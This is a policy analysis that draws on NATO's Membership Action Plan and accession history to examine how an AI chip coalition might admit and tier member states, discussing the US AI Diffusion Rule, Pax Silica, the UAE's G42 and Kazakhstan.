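NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in March 1999. Nine other countries still hoped to join, and that spring NATO created the Membership Action Plan to help them prepare.

The plan has five chapters. The political and economic chapter covers democracy, the peaceful settlement of disputes and civilian control of the armed forces. The defence chapter covers what a candidate's forces could contribute, the resources chapter covers its military budget, and the security chapter covers the protection of secret information. For the legal chapter, candidates check their laws against NATO's agreements.

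Each NATO candidate writes an annual national programme that sets targets and names the authorities responsible for meeting them. NATO officials hold workshops and write a yearly progress report, which the alliance's governing council discusses with the candidate. Candidates choose the activities they find useful and decide whether to follow NATO's advice.

NATO stated in the plan's founding text that taking part implied no timeframe for an invitation and no "guarantee of eventual membership". It also said that the plan was not a list of criteria. A country could therefore complete every programme and still have no claim to membership.

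According to the Croatian Foreign Ministry's *Chronological overview of participation in Membership Action Plan (MAP)*, ten countries had entered the plan by May 2002. Seven of them joined NATO together in 2004, and the other three waited longer.

| Country | Entered the plan | Joined NATO | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | 1999 | 2004 | 5 years |
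| Croatia | 2002 | 2009 | 7 years |
| Montenegro | 2009 | 2017 | 7.5 years |
| Albania | 1999 | 2009 | 10 years |
| North Macedonia | 1999 | 2020 | 21 years |

North Macedonia waited years to join NATO mostly because of a dispute with Greece over its name, not because of its army. Greece blocked its invitation in 2008, and the same dispute held up its EU talks. NATO admitted the country about a year after it changed its name, but the EU did not reward the change as quickly. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which NATO first offered a Membership Action Plan in 2010, is still not a member.

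### What candidacy changed at home

Reiter, in *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy*, found no correlation between NATO membership and the spread of democracy during or after the Cold War. Poast and Chinchilla (2020) compared the different dates when eastern European states joined NATO with the dates when they became more democratic. According to a summary by Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) in *Evaluating NATO enlargement*, Poast and Chinchilla concluded that the prospect of joining the EU was the main cause of democratization. NATO mainly affected civilian control of the military. Epstein (2016), in *Why NATO Enlargement Was a Good Idea*, considers this effect an important argument for enlargement.

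The effects of NATO and the EU are hard to separate, because all seven countries that joined NATO in 2004 were also EU candidates. Both left Slovakia out of their first round while Mečiar was in power, for example. Still, NATO plausibly had the most influence over armies, where it had expertise and made specific requests. An AI coalition might similarly improve a candidate's chip inspections without changing its politics much.

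### Georgia and Ukraine: a promise without a plan

In early 2008, Georgia and Ukraine wanted to join NATO's Membership Action Plan. The United States supported them at the Bucharest summit that April. Germany, France and some smaller members refused, saying that neither country was ready and that Russia might take offence, according to Christian Today's *NATO promises Ukraine and Georgia entry one day*.

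The leaders compromised by denying both countries the plan but declaring that both "will become members of NATO". The leaders called the plan the "next step" and asked their foreign ministers to review the applications in December, but the declaration set no date for membership. One NATO official called it a perfect compromise that sent everyone home happy, according to The Moscow Times' *NATO Deal Built on Ambiguity*. A member of Putin's delegation was also pleased, because some Europeans had listened to Russia.

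Russia and Georgia were at war by August. After nine days of fighting, Russia recognised Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. In December, NATO's foreign ministers gave Georgia and Ukraine annual national programmes, the plan's main working tool, but still did not admit them to the plan itself, so they lacked its political standing.

### Finland and Sweden: entry without a plan

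Finland and Sweden applied on 18 May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. NATO invited them six weeks later without asking them to go through the Membership Action Plan. Both were stable democracies whose forces had trained with NATO's since the 1990s, so they had little left to prepare.

Almost all of Finland and Sweden's wait to join NATO came from ratification, which every member had to complete. By October 2022, only Turkey and Hungary had not ratified. Finland's president had understood from his Turkish counterpart that April that Turkey would support Finland's application, but Turkey objected once the application became public. Turkey wanted Sweden to act against Kurdish groups that Turkey considers terrorist and to lift limits on arms sales. Sweden changed its constitution and passed a stricter terrorism law.

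Turkey and Hungary approved Finland's membership in March 2023, and Finland joined on 4 April, less than eleven months after applying. Sweden waited almost another year. Turkey, which the United States had earlier removed from its F-35 fighter programme, also linked its vote to buying American F-16s. Its parliament approved Sweden's membership in January 2024, and the US government cleared the F-16 sale within days. Hungary's parliament followed in February, three days after Hungary and Sweden announced that Hungary would buy four more Swedish fighter jets. Sweden joined on 7 March.

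Other governments tried to protect Finland and Sweden while they waited to join. The United Kingdom signed declarations with both a week before they applied, promising help if they were attacked. From July 2022 the two countries could also attend NATO meetings without a vote. But they were not yet covered by Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

### Ukraine since 2023

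In 2021, NATO leaders still described the Membership Action Plan as an integral part of Ukraine's path to membership, the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV reported. They dropped the requirement at their Vilnius summit in July 2023, but said they would invite Ukraine only when "Allies agree and conditions are met", without naming the conditions or a date. The waiver removed a formal stage, but the political disagreement that had kept Ukraine out remained.

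Ukraine was still outside NATO in December 2026, and the US government officially opposed its membership. In November the American envoy Jared Kushner proposed a guarantee similar to Article 5 as part of a peace agreement. *US says Russia open to NATO-style security guarantees for Ukraine* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Kushner said Russia appeared willing to accept this. Russia's deputy foreign minister then rejected any "quasi-membership", according to *Kushner Doubles Down on Push for NATO-Style Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (DeCamp, 2026). President Zelenskyy said Washington had also offered full membership if Ukraine gave up the rest of the Donbas region.

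Six NATO diplomats told Politico that a vague guarantee could hurt the alliance itself, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *NATO allies conflicted over U.S. proposal on Ukraine security guarantees* (2026). If Russia attacked again and the response was weak, members would also have reason to doubt Article 5.

### Did the 2008 promise provoke Russia?

Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, model why a rival might attack a country that is about to join an alliance. In each period, the candidate and its future ally try to complete the alliance, and they succeed with probability r. If they fail, the candidate offers the rival a share of whatever the two are disputing, and the rival either accepts or goes to war. War would give the rival a share w now, but only w′ once the alliance exists. It values each period at δ times the one before. No offer can prevent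 war if

r > (1 − δ)(1 − w) / [δ(w − w′)]

With w = 0.5, w′ = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.28. If r is 20%, there is no war, but the candidate has to leave the rival 86% of the disputed good in each period of waiting. If r is 30%, even leaving the rival all of it would not prevent an attack. The rival then attacks unless the first attempt to complete the alliance succeeds, so the chance of war is 70%. If r is 90%, the chance of war falls to 10%, because the rival seldom gets an opportunity to attack.

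Slow entry and nearly instant entry are therefore both safer than moderately fast entry. A weaker alliance also helps, because the rival has less to lose by waiting. If w′ is 0.4 instead of 0.3, peace holds for any r up to about 56%.

Benson and Smith see Georgia in 2008 as a case of dangerous acceleration. The Bucharest promise made membership look inevitable, and the December review made it look close, but Georgia had no protection in the meantime. Russia also had a way to block Georgia's accession, since NATO wanted candidates to settle territorial disputes before joining. In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president during the war, told Russian troops that Georgia would already be in NATO if Russia had not acted.

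Medvedev's remark is weaker evidence than it seems, because a leader has reason to tell soldiers that their war achieved something. Russia also had other quarrels with Georgia. An inquiry commissioned by the EU concluded in 2009 that the open fighting began when Georgia attacked South Ossetia's main town, after a long series of provocations. NATO had also just refused Georgia the plan, so membership may have looked further away after the summit than before.

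In *NATO enlargement*, Marten (2020) disputes the broader claim that enlargement turned Russia against the West. Marten argues that enlargement weakened the alliance, that Russia knew this, and that relations would probably have worsened anyway as Russia's influence declined. Lanoszka, as summarised by Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, argues that enlargement gave Europe a needed hedge against Russia and that NATO can deter attacks on its eastern members. On this view, the mistake in 2008 was to leave Georgia and Ukraine without a guarantee.

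The promise could have angered Russia without deterring it. The model explains the 2008 war better than the 2022 invasion, when Ukraine had no prospect of an invitation and r was presumably low. Finland joined without being attacked, which fits the model, but this is weak evidence because most of Russia's army was fighting in Ukraine.

Benson and Smith surveyed wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that any began as an attack to stop an alliance from forming. They suggest that allies usually avoid such wars by compensating the rival or forming the alliance more slowly. In 1990, for example, Moscow accepted a united Germany in NATO after Germany offered large loans, limited its army to 370,000 troops and gave Soviet forces time to leave. Benson and Smith also see NATO's Membership Action Plan as a deliberate way to slow entry. If they are right, the delays that frustrate candidates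 may also make a rival less likely to attack them.

### Choices for an AI coalition

The choices below are inferences from NATO's experience, since no AI coalition is known to have managed a formal queue of candidates. If a country applied to join an AI coalition, a rival would also be much more likely to respond with trade restrictions than with an invasion.

**Interim benefits.** A coalition could give candidates places in joint model tests, training for customs officers and access to models that developers run in their own data centres. It can withdraw all of these later, but it could not take back model weights or other secrets. In the earlier example, interim benefits worth 4 a year would cut a candidate's annual loss from 10 to 6. The EU's staged accession works in a similar way. If the benefits covered the whole loss, a candidate would have little reason to finish its reforms, so the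 coalition should stop them when the candidate misses its targets.

A fixed entry date would reassure the candidate, but the rival would also know how long it had to act. The coalition could instead set a deadline for its own decisions, for example by promising to accept the candidate, refuse it or list what is missing within six months of a complete application. Sweden's experience suggests that members should give formal approval before a candidacy becomes public, because a private assurance did not bind Turkey. Doing much of the preparation quietly could also shorten the period when the candidate is exposed, although a candidate that needs new laws cannot keep its plans secret for long.

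**Protection against retaliation.** China could restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and rare earths, as it has done in other disputes, or cancel orders from the candidate's companies. Members could promise replacement supplies, emergency loans or purchases of lost exports. The protection should begin when the application becomes public, as Britain's assurances did, and members should state what they will pay for and up to what amount. A vague promise could fail when the candidate needs it and make existing members doubt their own protection. If the promise has no limit, the candidate might be tempted to provoke China at the coalition's expense.

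The coalition could also give China less reason to retaliate by stating publicly that membership restricts only advanced chips and leaves the candidate's other trade with China alone. This would correspond to a smaller shift in power in Benson and Smith's model.

**Limits on stockpiling.** A candidate that expects strict controls at entry has a reason to buy chips before the controls apply, and so do companies that plan to resell the chips or rent them to barred users. If a country normally imports 2,000 advanced chips a month and doubles its orders during an 18-month wait, it will enter with 36,000 extra chips. An exemption for chips bought before entry would leave all of them outside the controls. Such exemptions can last a long time, as China showed when it used old contracts to justify reactor sales to Pakistan.

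The simplest remedy is to apply the entry conditions to every advanced chip in the country, whatever its purchase date, and to start the registry on the day the country applies. Suppliers could also keep monthly sales to the country near their earlier average until inspections begin. This cap would be hard on a country building its first large data centres, and a slow coalition could use it to keep a candidate short of chips for years. The cap should therefore lapse if the coalition misses its deadline for a decision.

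## Dividing membership into levels

Graduated membership lets a coalition offer a candidate some benefits without offering all of them. The United States has sorted countries into levels of access to AI twice since January 2025. It first used the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation with exact limits on chips, and later Pax Silica, which relies on a series of declarations that are vague about the value of each level.

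### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but the buyer's country determined how easy it was to get a licence or qualify for an exemption. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), sets out the three groups of countries.

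The top group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven other European countries. Companies from these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence after certifying that they would not pass them on. The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. BIS would normally refuse licence applications from this group. All other countries were in the middle group.

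Each middle country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached this cap, then refuse the rest. A government could double its cap by signing assurances that aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

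Companies could also apply for a status of their own, and chips for approved companies did not count towards the national cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company from the top group could become a "universal validated end user", which let it install chips in middle countries without a licence for each shipment, as long as it kept no more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one of them and no more than 25% in all of them together. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. A company from any country outside the bottom group could become a "national validated end user", which let it accumulate up to 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027.

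*The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists 19 requirements for approval for the universal status, from vetting staff to disposing of old chips. It predicts that applicants from the middle group would face extra scrutiny over their ties to Chinese suppliers.

### Malaysia's allocation

Malaysia was in the middle group. The table shows how many H100s could have entered the country by the end of 2027. The limits come from the rule, but the number of buyers and the size of the global company are invented.

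| Route into Malaysia | H100s |
|---|---|
| National cap | 50,000 |
| Increase if the government signs assurances | 50,000 |
| One national validated end user | 320,000 |
| One universal validated end user that owns 2 million H100s worldwide | 140,000 |
| Twenty small buyers, each importing 1,700 a year for three years | 102,000 |
| Total | 662,000 |

The government's signature accounts for 50,000 of these chips, less than 8% of the total. Approval of a single national company accounts for more than six times as many. The signature would probably have had an indirect effect too, because BIS strongly encouraged companies from the middle group to get their government's assurances before applying.

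The national cap was small compared with the data centre capacity Malaysia was building. CSIS cites a projection that the country's capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, with nearly half of it designed for AI chips. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment, so 50,000 would use about 70 megawatts, or 2% of the projected capacity. The full 662,000 would use only about 930 megawatts.

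The number of chips allowed under the cap would also have fallen as chips improved, because BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP). A cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed 50,000 H100s, but only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. This made sense as a limit on total computing power, but a country that spent three years preparing data centres for 50,000 chips could have filled fewer than half the places with B200s.

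### Objections from allies and industry

Some of the strongest objections concerned which countries were in the middle group. It included Poland and the three Baltic states, although they belong to NATO and had strongly backed American security policy, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and Yemen. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, notes that every middle country "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" faced a cap. CSIS suggests that, besides friendship, Washington unofficially considered whether a country's export controls and enforcement matched its own. If so, a government such as Poland's could not learn from the rule what it would have to improve.

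CSIS also objects to the gap between the top and middle groups, reading the rule as an attempt to keep middle countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. A middle country could raise its cap but could not qualify for the top group. Defenders of the rule could answer that few of these countries had been likely to build frontier models anyway, but CSIS argues that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it that it may not try. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) calls the likely result a "two-tiered world order" and argues that the rule could have the opposite of its intended effect.

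The US cloud provider Oracle campaigned publicly against the rule. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS thought this investment would probably break the 7% limit. To keep the investment, Oracle would have had to expand much faster in top-group countries to lower Malaysia's share of its computing power.

The rule improved access for some middle countries. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had already needed a licence for any advanced chip, so the exemption for small orders and the national caps gave them a clearer route than before. The United Arab Emirates, which had spent months negotiating chip deals one at a time, stood to benefit from the company status but still resented its place. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) reports that the Emirates, India and Singapore objected to being kept a generation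 behind. A level can therefore improve a country's access and still offend its government if the government compares itself with the countries above it.

The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. In early May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the administration planned a simpler framework. Later that month, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to begin on 15 May, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The official record of the rule from BIS (2025) links it to a planned regulation titled "Rescinding". The Commerce Department denied later reports of a revival, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

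Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling or pushed middle countries towards Chinese chips. The only evidence is how governments and companies reacted to the announcement, and some of them had reason to exaggerate the harm because they were lobbying for changes. Forecasts from the time also deserve caution, since CSIS thought Trump would more likely than not keep and expand the rule.

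### The levels of Pax Silica

Pax Silica has never published a list of levels, but its texts and meetings have produced at least four.

| Level | Who is in it | What it asks | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 countries by June 2026 | Support for pro-growth AI policy | General cooperation on access to AI and on digital infrastructure |
| Guest or partner that has not signed the Declaration | Canada and Taiwan, among others | No common duty | Attendance at some meetings |
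| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Statements of intent on supply chains, investment and sensitive technology | Help with buying American AI products, and a chance of joint projects |
| San Francisco Declaration | Ten countries in November 2026 | Cooperation to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | A part in five proposed working groups |

Some non-signatories moved up quickly. Soon after the launch in December 2025, Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* listed Canada, Taiwan and the EU as guests, and the United Arab Emirates as a participant that did not sign. The Emirates signed a month later and the EU in June 2026, but Canada had still not signed in August. No published rule explains what the Emirates did to move up that Canada has not done.

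The help for signatories of the Declaration consists of what the State Department calls "concierge" services for governments that want to buy American AI. The Atlantic Council points out that companies from outside the United States, including those from signatory countries, appear to be ineligible for the consortiums that will sell packages of American AI abroad.

The San Francisco Declaration describes more precisely what its signatories want to protect. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), it covers sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing know-how whose theft could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that manage them.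 The five working groups would cover pro-innovation policies, AI use in major industries, supply chains, "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs, and the security of AI itself.

The AI supply chain security declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The declaration's categories are broad enough to cover most of a modern economy, and some EU governments worried that it would limit their freedom to regulate. The article says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were nevertheless expected to sign within days. A government can sign such a text easily because it can decide later what counts as sensitive. Whether the signatories can agree on a list will become clear in the working groups.

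### How states are chosen

The Diffusion Rule ranked countries mainly by how far Washington trusted them with chips, while Pax Silica selects them more by what they can contribute. The Atlantic Council lists the apparent reasons: chip manufacturing in Japan and South Korea, minerals in Australia, engineers in India, energy and state investment funds in the Gulf, and telecommunications equipment in Sweden. The resulting groups differ a good deal. Five of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group, while Canada and Taiwan had been in its top group.

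At a Hudson Institute event in January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US official who runs Pax Silica, rejected a "purity test" for countries that had done business with China, since the United States "would quickly run out of friends". He said Washington would instead "trust but verify" and ask partners for specific safeguards. The importance of a partner's ties to China would depend on what it contributed, he said, because minerals are much less sensitive than semiconductor manufacturing. This is a reasonable basis for levels, since a mineral supplier could join without meeting the standards for a country that receives the best chips. But the safeguards Helberg mentioned do not appear in the Declaration, so a candidate has to learn about them in private talks.

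How early a country signed seems to have mattered for admission to the highest level. The ten countries that signed the new text at the "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which had signed in January and February 2026. No published account mentions a check of their export controls beforehand.

### Singapore's double status

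Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the first day and the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the United States announced a rule requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries. None of the other four had signed in San Francisco. Singapore's signatures placed it among the coalition's ten closest partners, but the new rule treated it as a diversion risk.

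Singapore's trade and digital development ministries said they were studying the measure and discussing its scope with American officials. They also promised to act against firms that break Singapore's laws, according to eNCA's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs* (2026). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, discussed the rule at a conference in San Francisco, where Singapore had just signed the declaration. She said Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed was continuing, according to Stan's *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (2026).

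The two decisions can be defended separately. Helberg valued Singapore for its ports and for its factories, which he said make 10% of the world's semiconductors. BIS was concerned about companies such as Megaspeed. A country can be an excellent partner in logistics and still have data centres that rent chips to the wrong customers. The State Department also runs Pax Silica, while the Commerce Department runs licensing. Helberg had said in January that American security concerns about exporting advanced technology had "not disappeared".

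Singapore's signatures did not get it an exemption, a longer transition or, as far as is known, a say in the rule before BIS published it. The Diffusion Rule had put Singapore in the middle group, but it offered more in one respect, because BIS would normally have approved licences for the country's first 50,000 chips. Neither Pax Silica text gives Singapore a number of chips to plan around.

### What a level is worth without licences

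If licences do not depend on membership, the value of the chips does not affect a state's decision to join. For example, if chips are worth 100 to a state and it has a 70% chance of getting licences whether or not it signs, signing adds nothing to its expected benefit from chips. If signing raises the chance to 80%, it adds 10, which would not make up for damage of 15 to the state's ties with China. China has signed neither text but has been able to buy some H200s under licence.

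A signatory might still gain from joint investment, from better access to the American market for its minerals, which Helberg said was under discussion, or from being asked first when a project needs a partner. These benefits may well be enough for a mineral producer, but signing looks less valuable than it did before November for a state that mainly wants computing power.

The coalition could connect the two systems without giving up American control of licences. BIS could promise to decide applications from San Francisco signatories within 30 days, or to consult a signatory before naming it in a new rule. It could also offer operators in those countries the exemption that American companies already have, subject to the same monthly reports. Any of these would give the highest level a benefit that lower levels lack, and BIS could still refuse a suspicious buyer.

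### Is Pax Silica too loose?

Bean argued early on that Pax Silica's choice of partners looked haphazard, that officials had rushed its launch, and that it lacked specific projects or incentives. He added that partners understandably had little confidence that the United States would stay committed. By August 2026, critics were calling the initiative non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it left out Canada and Mexico. Bean repeats these criticisms but still considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind.

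Its defenders can point to its growth from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months. The EU's signature is the best evidence that loose terms helped. In January, Helberg said that the United States and the EU did not "see eye to eye" on regulating AI and software, and called this the main obstacle to working together on economic security. Five months later, the EU signed a text that does not mention regulation. According to the European Commission, the EU had adopted a package on European technological sovereignty shortly before signing. An agreement that required the EU to weaken its AI laws would almost certainly have failed.

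The Declaration's wording may also have become easier to accept. The December 2025 text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence invoking President Trump's appeal for economic alliances under American leadership. A copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence. If later signatories received the shorter version, the omission removed an embarrassment for some governments but didn't change any commitment.

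Loose terms may not have caused the rapid growth. Some governments may have signed to improve their chances in tariff talks, and Helberg said Trump's tariff policy was probably "our biggest source of leverage". The growth also does not show that a broad coalition can later become stricter. The San Francisco text suggests one way to try, by letting a smaller group go first and leaving the original Declaration as it is. This avoids the problem Gilligan studied, in which every member has to accept the same policy, but it will help only if the smaller group takes on real duties.

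### Choosing the number of levels

If a coalition has too few levels, countries that pose very different risks get the same terms, as Switzerland and Yemen did under the Diffusion Rule. A small difference in how officials judge two countries can also lead to a large difference in access. Under the same rule, for example, Germany could buy unlimited chips while neighbouring Poland had a cap of 50,000.

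Large steps between levels also give many states little or no reason to take the next one. Under the Diffusion Rule, signing assurances raised a country's cap from 50,000 chips to 100,000. This did nothing for a country that wanted 40,000, and it left a country that wanted 300,000 still 200,000 short unless its companies won approval. The offer was most useful to countries that wanted between 50,000 and 100,000. More steps would have given more governments a reason to improve their controls, but BIS would have had to assess countries more often, and governments would have had more boundaries to lobby over.

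A coalition could avoid arbitrary boundaries by basing its levels on what members share. States at the lowest level would take part in talks, training and joint tests, with no security duties. States at the middle level would receive controlled chips and have to keep a registry and admit inspectors. States at the highest level would have access to secrets, such as unpublished test results, and would have to provide much stricter protection. A government that disliked its level could then see which duty it had not met.

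### Promotion and demotion

A coalition can promote a state automatically once the state meets published conditions, or let the members decide. The trade-off is the same as the one between fixed criteria and bargained terms at entry, but the coalition can choose differently for each level. For example, a state could automatically receive more chips when inspectors confirm that its registry is accurate, but need a vote of the members to gain access to secrets.

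CSIS recommended clear requirements for moving up from the middle group and, if the top group had to stay closed, an intermediate "Tier 2A". Countries with large AI projects could enter it by strengthening their enforcement, and their companies would receive higher caps and faster approval. CSIS also wanted BIS to revise the caps every year so that they would not shrink as chips improved. An intermediate level would have rewarded countries such as Malaysia for better controls, but it would not have resolved the complaint about permanent second-class status, and countries that could rise no further would have had no further reward to work for.

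Levels also let a coalition punish a member without expelling it. Members may be more willing to move a state down one level than to expel it, and the state still has a reason to cooperate because it can move back up. Aviation authorities use a mild version of this when they stop a country's airlines from adding routes but let them keep existing ones. Pax Silica has no published procedure for demotion. Singapore's experience comes close to an informal demotion, since its access got worse while its formal standing improved. A coalition should tell a state what it did wrong and how to regain its place, which a rule that only names five countries does not do.

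### A level for companies

Approving companies separately from countries helps a careful operator in a country with weak controls. It also lets the coalition punish one company by withdrawing its status, without harming the rest of the country. But if companies can get all the chips they want on their own, their government has less reason to pass export controls. In the Malaysian example, one approved company could import more than three times as many chips as the country could under its doubled cap. A coalition could keep the incentives for both companies and governments by accepting applications only from companies whose government has already put the basic controls into law.

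The Diffusion Rule's company levels also favoured American firms. Large US cloud companies already met many of the security requirements, while a new Malaysian operator would have had to build a compliance system and then pass a review by four US departments. CSIS expected that some operators with loans to repay would lease their buildings to American companies rather than wait for approval. In that case, the rule would have improved security partly by transferring business to the United States. The exemption for American-owned companies in the November 2026 rule could have the same effect.

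## Whether conditional access attracts hedging states

Supporters of conditional access expect hedging states to accept the terms because computing power is scarce and only a few suppliers sell the best chips. If supporters are right, hedging states will remove Chinese equipment and tighten their export controls, and the states that want the most chips will concede the most. Critics expect the conditions to outweigh the benefits of aligning with Washington. They think states facing strict terms will buy Chinese chips, join China's organisation or try to build their own supply, especially if Washington insists on exclusivity.

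The concessions a state made to meet a condition, and what it received in return, are a better test of these predictions than signatures on declarations that demand so little. Of the hedging states, the United Arab Emirates has probably given up the most.

### The United Arab Emirates and its Chinese suppliers

G42 is the leading AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The company used equipment from China's Huawei, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese technology firms, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chip exports to much of the Middle East. That December, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because "we cannot work with both sides".

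A month later, the chairman of a US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 itself. By February 2024, G42's fund said it had sold its Chinese investments. Press reports suggested that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investor linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, had taken over the fund's management, so G42 may have cut its ties to China more completely than the UAE did.

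In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances on security, export compliance and responsible use of AI, in an agreement that Microsoft called the first of its kind. Unlike an ordinary end-user assurance, the deal also put an American company in a good position to notice if G42 broke its promises.

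The two governments announced a broader AI partnership in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, with plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its national security regulations further with American ones and to protect US technology against diversion. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

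| Stage | Date | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, according to press reports | May 2025 | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| Licensed to Microsoft for the Emirates | September 2025 | The equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Licensed to G42 | November 2025 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| Already in Microsoft's Emirati data centres | November 2025 | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s |

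The A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, has about a third of the H100's processing performance, so Microsoft's installed chips were equal to about 6,800 H100s. The new licences added the equivalent of about 19,000 more. G42's licence covered 35,000 of the 100,000 chips it had reportedly expected each year. The licence came 23 months after Peng Xiao said the company was dropping Chinese hardware. Deliveries since then are much less well documented than promises and licences.

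The Emirati case supports the view that scarce chips draw states in. G42 gave up suppliers and investments that it would probably have kept if Nvidia chips had been freely available. In terms of the earlier joining condition, the reward (B) was very large, and G42 accepted the burden of compliance (C) long before it received most of that reward. But Washington had also worsened the outside option, because G42 risked export restrictions aimed at it by name if it kept its Chinese suppliers.

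The Emirates had refused a broader condition in 2021, when American officials wanted it to remove Huawei from its telephone networks before it received F-35 fighter jets. It suspended the talks that December, citing cost and restrictions on its sovereignty, among other reasons. Replacing a national network would have cost far more than changing one company's suppliers, and the reward was jets rather than chips. Still, the same government accepted a narrow break with China after refusing a wide one. It joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in 2024, and then signed both Pax Silica texts in 2026.

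### Kazakhstan joins both coalitions

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, also signed a joint statement on AI cooperation that day, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 16 July, Kazakhstan and 28 other countries founded WAICO in Shanghai. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) describes maps that were circulating online by August, with Pax Silica's signatories in blue and WAICO's members in red. Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups.

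The United States had the most to offer in hardware. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s. The first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. In June 2026 the AI ministry and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. Madiyev says the site will hold 100,000 advanced processors, at a planned cost of $10 billion, and he hopes to open 186 megawatts of capacity there in 2027.

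Kazakhstan still has to trust Washington to approve the chips, because a framework agreement is not an export licence. But it had obtained H200s before it joined Pax Silica, which suggests membership was not a condition of buying them. Investment may have mattered more than access to chips. Alimzhanov (2026), in *Kazakhstan’s Pax Silica Accession Bodes Well for Foreign Investment*, presents the signature as a signal to investors.

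Kazakhstan also has minerals to trade. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada. It already produces copper, titanium and beryllium, and a Kazakh mining group plans a plant that would make 15 tonnes of gallium a year. The United States could not easily replace it as a supplier, so Kazakhstan has more room to hedge than a country that only buys chips.

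On the other side, China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners. A Chinese company, 01.AI, helped launch AlemLLM, the Kazakh national language model. China's foreign ministry said it would seek closer coordination on AI strategies, rules and technical standards, according to *Experts* (2026), an Astana Times article on Kazakhstan's balancing. A seat in WAICO could therefore give Kazakhstan some influence over those rules, even though China has promised only modest material support.

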